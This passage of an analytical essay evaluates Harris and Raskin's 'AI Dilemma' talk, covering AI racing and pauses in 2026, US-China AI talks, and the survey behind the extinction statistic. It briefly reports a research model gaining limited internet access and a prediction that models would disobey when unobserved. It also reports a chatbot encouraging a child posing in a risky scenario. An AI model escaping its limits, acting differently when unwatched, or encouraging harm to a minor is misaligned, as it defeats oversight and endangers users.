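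Raskin called China "the perfect and easiest excuse" for racing. He thinks the United States started the race to build the most powerful system, while China is mainly racing to deploy AI in ways that strengthen its society. If so, American companies have more to fear from each other than from China. But his description of China also reverses what he and Harris said in 2023, when they cited its reluctance to deploy AI as a reason America could wait. A country that followed the talk's advice in 2026 would slow deployment, which by Raskin's account is where China is trying hardest.

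### Racing and restraint in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

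OpenAI did not make either pause conditional on what its rivals did, so a company can stop alone, at least briefly. That does not refute Harris's claim that no company can stop the race alone, and eleven days is far short of the six months in the pause letter. The second pause also followed an incident that a delay in public deployment would not have prevented, because the model was still in research.

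Moonshot made a more lasting sacrifice by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot showed restraint while still racing and kept most of a very large gain. It also published the weights in November, so others can try to train the missing skills back in. Still, a Chinese company deliberately made its product worse at something, which the China objection would not lead anyone to expect.

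The American chip rule of November 2026 is a clear case of racing, though it works by slowing the rival. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), companies now need licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had used such data centers abroad to get around the limits on importing chips. In the talk, Harris praised earlier export controls as a way to "keep the asymmetry going".

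A longer lead could make the race safer by giving the leader time to be careful. But this only helps if the leader uses that time for safety, and the rule does not require American companies to do so. Critics such as Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argue that the controls push China to develop its own chips sooner. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new curbs among the threats to the détente between the two countries.

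Two days after the rule took effect, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. This first step toward coordination took 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, likely for the reason Raskin gave in June: drones that have to consult a human will lose to drones that don't. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, so governments would have little reason to trust each other's promises without inspections, and inspectors would have trouble establishing how a drone's software behaves in battle.

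### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. They held the first talks in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

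In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

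An alert channel does not limit what either country builds, so it is not yet coordination in the sense of the third rule, but it may make coordination easier. Shared testing methods could bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer. This matters because in the worked game, one player's optimism was enough to make both race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban.

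MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for modest talks in which the two countries would exchange technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without discussing export controls. This is more realistic than the center's call for international limits because neither side has to give anything up, but for the same reason it would change the race little.

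Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Yet Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed on one limit: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also insisted that American labs must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

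This pledge comes closest to what Harris and Raskin mean by coordination. It goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the word "major" would still allow many drones, and Bessent described no way to check that either side is complying. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

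Some researchers think that people who warn about an AI race may be making it worse. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of winning and losing is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages fear of the other side, makes cooperation harder and can start the race it describes. During the Cold War, for example, John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor that did not exist, and the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

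Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superhuman AI, and warned that American claims of such a race could become self-fulfilling. He does not oppose slowing down, and he signed the 2023 pause letter.

Harris and Raskin are partly open to this criticism. They describe the race in order to end it, but Harris also assured his audience that "we want to make sure we don't lose to China", which accepts that there is something to lose. Raskin has since given a similar warning about the word "inevitable". He said in the June interview that calling an outcome inevitable is "like casting a spell", because people who believe it do nothing and so make it true. Under the second rule, a technology that confers power "will" start a race, which comes close to calling the race inevitable.

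The effect of talking about an AI race depends on which game the two sides are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it expects the other to do, so such talk changes little. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so persuading each that the other is racing is enough to make both race. In his argument from self-interest, Raskin says AI is becoming a stag hunt. If he is right, careless talk of a race is more dangerous now than it was in 2023. False reassurance is dangerous too, because the worst position in a stag hunt is to be careful when the rival isn't. Accurate news of restraint would help, and one small example is a Chinese lab that accepted a score nine and a half points lower on a hacking test.

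## How accurate was the talk, and do its errors weaken the rules?

Early in the talk, before presenting the rules, Harris said that half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct" because people fail to control AI. He said the statistic had surprised him, and he repeated it near the end. It has drawn more criticism than anything else in the talk.

### The survey behind the statistic

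The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked some of them how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sundin (2023) reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 162 people answered this question and 81 of them said 10% or more.

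Harris had the arithmetic right, but he left out "severe disempowerment", which could describe a world where people survive but no longer make important decisions. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to the survey's critics, Grace concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Harris also presented the answers of 162 authors from two conferences as the view of AI researchers in general.

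His critics, in turn, misjudged the response rate. Sundin divided 162 by 4,271 and concluded that 4% had answered the question. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) put the figure at 3% of those contacted and 20% of respondents, percentages that fit the 149 people who answered a different question. But most respondents never saw the question about control, because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. It had explained this before the talk in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. A random 162 respondents are a fair sample of all 738, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

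The survey's main weakness is missing responses. Most of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied, and 27% of those who did reply quit before the end. If everyone who quit did so before reaching the question and would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from half to about 36%.

Harris could have used a safer figure. AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity. Of the 559 who answered, 48% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That is close to the half Harris cited, and it comes from a much larger group. But Harris also didn't mention that a quarter of them gave this outcome no chance, or that on average respondents thought an extremely good outcome more likely than an extremely bad one, by 24%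 to 14%.

Grace and her colleagues ran the survey again in October 2023 and got 2,778 responses, 15% of the people they contacted at six conferences and journals. The question about control got 661 answers, and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more. On the question with five outcomes, the share was 38%. Harris's statistic therefore held up in a sample four times as large, though he had picked the wording that produces the highest number.

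The new survey had critics too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he had declined to take part because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how human extinction would happen. Others objected that AI Impacts takes money from effective altruist organizations, which have long campaigned on this risk.

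Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. That is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. It is less reassuring about the quality of the estimates, since the median hardly varied with how much people had thought about the subject.

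Other evidence suggests these numbers are not very reliable. In 2022 the median answer was 10% for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, but only 5% for either outcome through AI in any way, which includes loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted himself, but the two medians are hard to reconcile. Grace and her colleagues also cite a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which people with strong forecasting records put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. College graduates in that research gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events.

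A more recent survey does not contradict Harris, though it may seem to. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers asked more than 4,000 of their colleagues an open question about AI, and only 3% said they were most worried about a threat to human existence. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

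People inside the companies still give estimates like these. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted the view that people who offer such odds are "just giving you their gut feeling", and noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Harris was entitled to say that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but he was wrong to present their guesses as measurements.

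### Would you board the plane?

Harris made this worse by asking the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it saw a 10% chance that "everybody goes down". He, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari opened a *New York Times* essay with the same comparison on March 24, 2023, which Fortune (2023) covered the same day. According to Sundin, Harari also credited the result to "over 700 top academics", roughly the number who took any part of the survey.

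Aircraft engineers estimate risk from test flights, known materials and decades of accident reports. Sundin objected that nobody had a blueprint for superintelligent AI, so asking about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about a jumbo jet. This is a fair point about expertise, but the lack of a blueprint is hardly reassuring about the risk.

The comparison also leaves out the great benefits that many of the respondents expected from AI. A traveler who waits for the next flight loses only a few hours. Surgery that might cure or kill the patient would be a closer match. Harris and Raskin could use that comparison too, because a sensible patient would not want the surgeon to rush.

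According to The Daily Beast, the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the statistic in an interview, pointing out that it came from one question with about 150 responses. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey," but he and Raskin had not cited another in the talk.

### The charge of panic

Steven Levy attended a presentation and criticized it in WIRED under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic". He agreed that companies should release AI thoughtfully, but wrote that it was "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse", as quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

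Levy's complaint is fair, even though the speakers set aside the "AGI apocalypse", their name for AI escaping human control, and spent most of the talk on scams, persuasion and surveillance. Harris twice gave the extinction statistic, which is about the scenario they had set aside. The audience therefore heard a number about future machines that nobody can control, followed by a request to slow the release of chatbots.

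In the Techdirt article, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused Harris of making a business of panic and offering no evidence that AI is worse than nuclear weapons. She also cited a complaint that he had never shown that social media designers can deliberately put unwanted thoughts in people's heads. The demand for evidence is reasonable, and the weaknesses in the research on social media support it. Her description of the talk is less reliable. She called it a lecture on how AI could wipe out humanity, and she wrote that a "doomer" believes, among other things, that only he and a few others can stop AI. But Harris told his audience that he did not know the answers and wanted them to talk to each other. In Scientific American she raised another common objection, that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. That objection applies better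 to the statistic than to the talk's examples, several of which were current harms.

Weiss-Blatt also mocked the *Times* essay for calling AI an "alien intelligence". The talk uses similar language. Harris said he did not mean that language models have minds and goals of their own, but he later compared training them to bopping a nine-year-old on the nose, and predicted that the models would disobey once the trainer left the room. Anyone who took the comparison literally would conclude that the models do have minds and goals.

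The Daily Beast treated the talk as a sequel to an earlier panic about social media. It recalled Harris's claim in *The Social Dilemma* that nobody complained this way about the bicycle, although people in the 1890s complained about bicycles a great deal. It also blamed exaggerated fears for real damage, such as the obstruction of nuclear power. These examples are a good reason to consider the harm that caution can do, but they can't show that a particular warning is false, and some of the people warning about AI knew the technology far better than Harris did. The Connector, a newsletter that had likened the talk to a "policy panic attack", took the danger more seriously a week later, after warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others, but still thought poorly of Harris and Raskin as guides.

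### The case for frightening people

Harris and Raskin frightened people on purpose. Harris said that AI is too abstract to grasp without a "visceral" sense of how fast it is changing, and that evolution never prepared people for exponential growth. Raskin compared the listener's mind to a rubber band that stretches to take in a new idea and then snaps back. He said his own mind did the same whenever he opened Twitter and saw an impressive new feature.

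Their model was *The Day After*, the 1983 film that Raskin still cited in 2026. Harris said that 100 million Americans watched it and that the Soviet Union broadcast it in 1987, which he said helped the two countries reach a shared understanding of nuclear war. The Soviet broadcast came too late to influence the Reykjavik summit of 1986. The film's effect on Ronald Reagan is also hard to separate from the effects of other events, including Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and a NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed the Soviets.

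Harris was more interested in the long studio debate that ABC broadcast after the film. The debate included people who defended the nuclear arsenal. Raskin wanted the heads of the AI companies to hold a similar televised discussion with safety experts and civic leaders. That is a good proposal, and it would use fear better than the talk did, since nobody on stage at the talk argued the other side. The film also shows that a warning can be vivid without bad statistics, because its makers didn't need a survey to establish what a warhead does to a city.

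### What happened to the other claims

Researchers still dispute Raskin's claim that language models fail at arithmetic as they grow until, "boom", they can do it, and that nobody can predict when. A few weeks after the talk, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is correct, and larger models get each digit right 50%, then 80%, then 95% of the time. The share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement looks like a leap. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that, even with gentler scoring, some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model's overall prediction error falls below a threshold.

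The claim about theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, was wrong as stated. Raskin said that by November 2022 a model had almost reached the level of a nine-year-old. His claim came from an early paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had given models a test used with children. In one version, a woman reads the label "chocolate" on a closed bag of popcorn, and the person or model being tested has to say what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman showed before the talk that small changes made the model fail. When he made the bag transparent, the model still answered chocolate. Kosinski added stricter controls before publishing his final paper in 2024, and the November 2022 model then solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old. Raskin was right that the ability was improving quickly, but researchers still disagree about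 whether such tests measure theory of mind.

The talk's boldest prediction was that "2024 will be the last human election". Raskin explained that people would still run for office, but "whoever has the greater compute power will win". Taken literally, the prediction is about elections after 2024, so the 2028 presidential election will be the clearest test. The claim about computing power already looks doubtful. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. The chatbots changed minds, but training and prompting them to persuade mattered more than making the models bigger or tailoring the messages to each person. Campaigns may well win votes with chatbots, but not simply by having the most computing power. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also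 made them less accurate, which supports Raskin's broader worry.

The talk was most accurate about mathematics. Raskin described a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected AI to solve 52% of a set of competition problems within four years, and AI passed 50% in less than one year. His guess that AI would get close to 100% in 2023 was about a year too early. Grace and her colleagues note that AI still trailed people at competition mathematics in a report from April 2024, three months before a Google DeepMind system earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers they surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI has since solved several such problems.

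Raskin used the contest to show that even experts are poor at predicting AI. If he is right, their forecasts about extinction also deserve little weight. Those forecasts could be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic, but it is inconsistent to call experts' forecasts unreliable and also use them as grounds for alarm.

"AI makes stronger AI" has also come true. In March 2023 the evidence was thin. Some models produced some of their own training data, and one could make a quarter of the programs it worked on run 2.5 times faster. Raskin admitted that nobody had fully applied this to AI itself. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut the training time of Gemini, the model it runs on, by 1%. AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build it. The claim of a "double exponential", in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially,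 is much stronger, and a few years of faster progress are not enough to establish it.

Harris and Raskin also predicted a "race to intimacy", in which companies compete to supply the chatbot a person feels closest to, but this got less attention. Raskin had tested Snapchat's new chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old planning a trip with a man 18 years older, and the chatbot responded encouragingly. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters.

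### Errors that reach the rules

None of the three rules depends on the extinction statistic, which concerns the size of the danger. In the game with two developers, a larger danger makes a race less likely. If Harris exaggerated the risk, the second rule is therefore better supported than his talk suggested, but the third is somewhat weaker because the race would end in a smaller tragedy.

The dispute about sudden abilities matters to the first rule because a company has an excuse for missing responsibilities it could not foresee. If the jumps mostly result from how researchers score the models, companies can foresee more than Raskin allowed and have less of an excuse, so his mistake would strengthen the duty he wanted to give them.

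AI that helps to build better AI makes the second rule more plausible, because a company that gets ahead can use its lead to get further ahead. The race to intimacy is a direct example of that rule, at least where companies copy each other's products for fear of losing users. The claims about theory of mind and elections are mainly relevant to how much harm persuasive AI could do.

The errors that affect the rules are in the talk's historical claims. Harris and Raskin based the first rule largely on the story that Brandeis invented privacy from scratch, and the other two on social media, where the evidence for the worst harms is weak. Critics focused far more on a survey question that the rules don't depend on.
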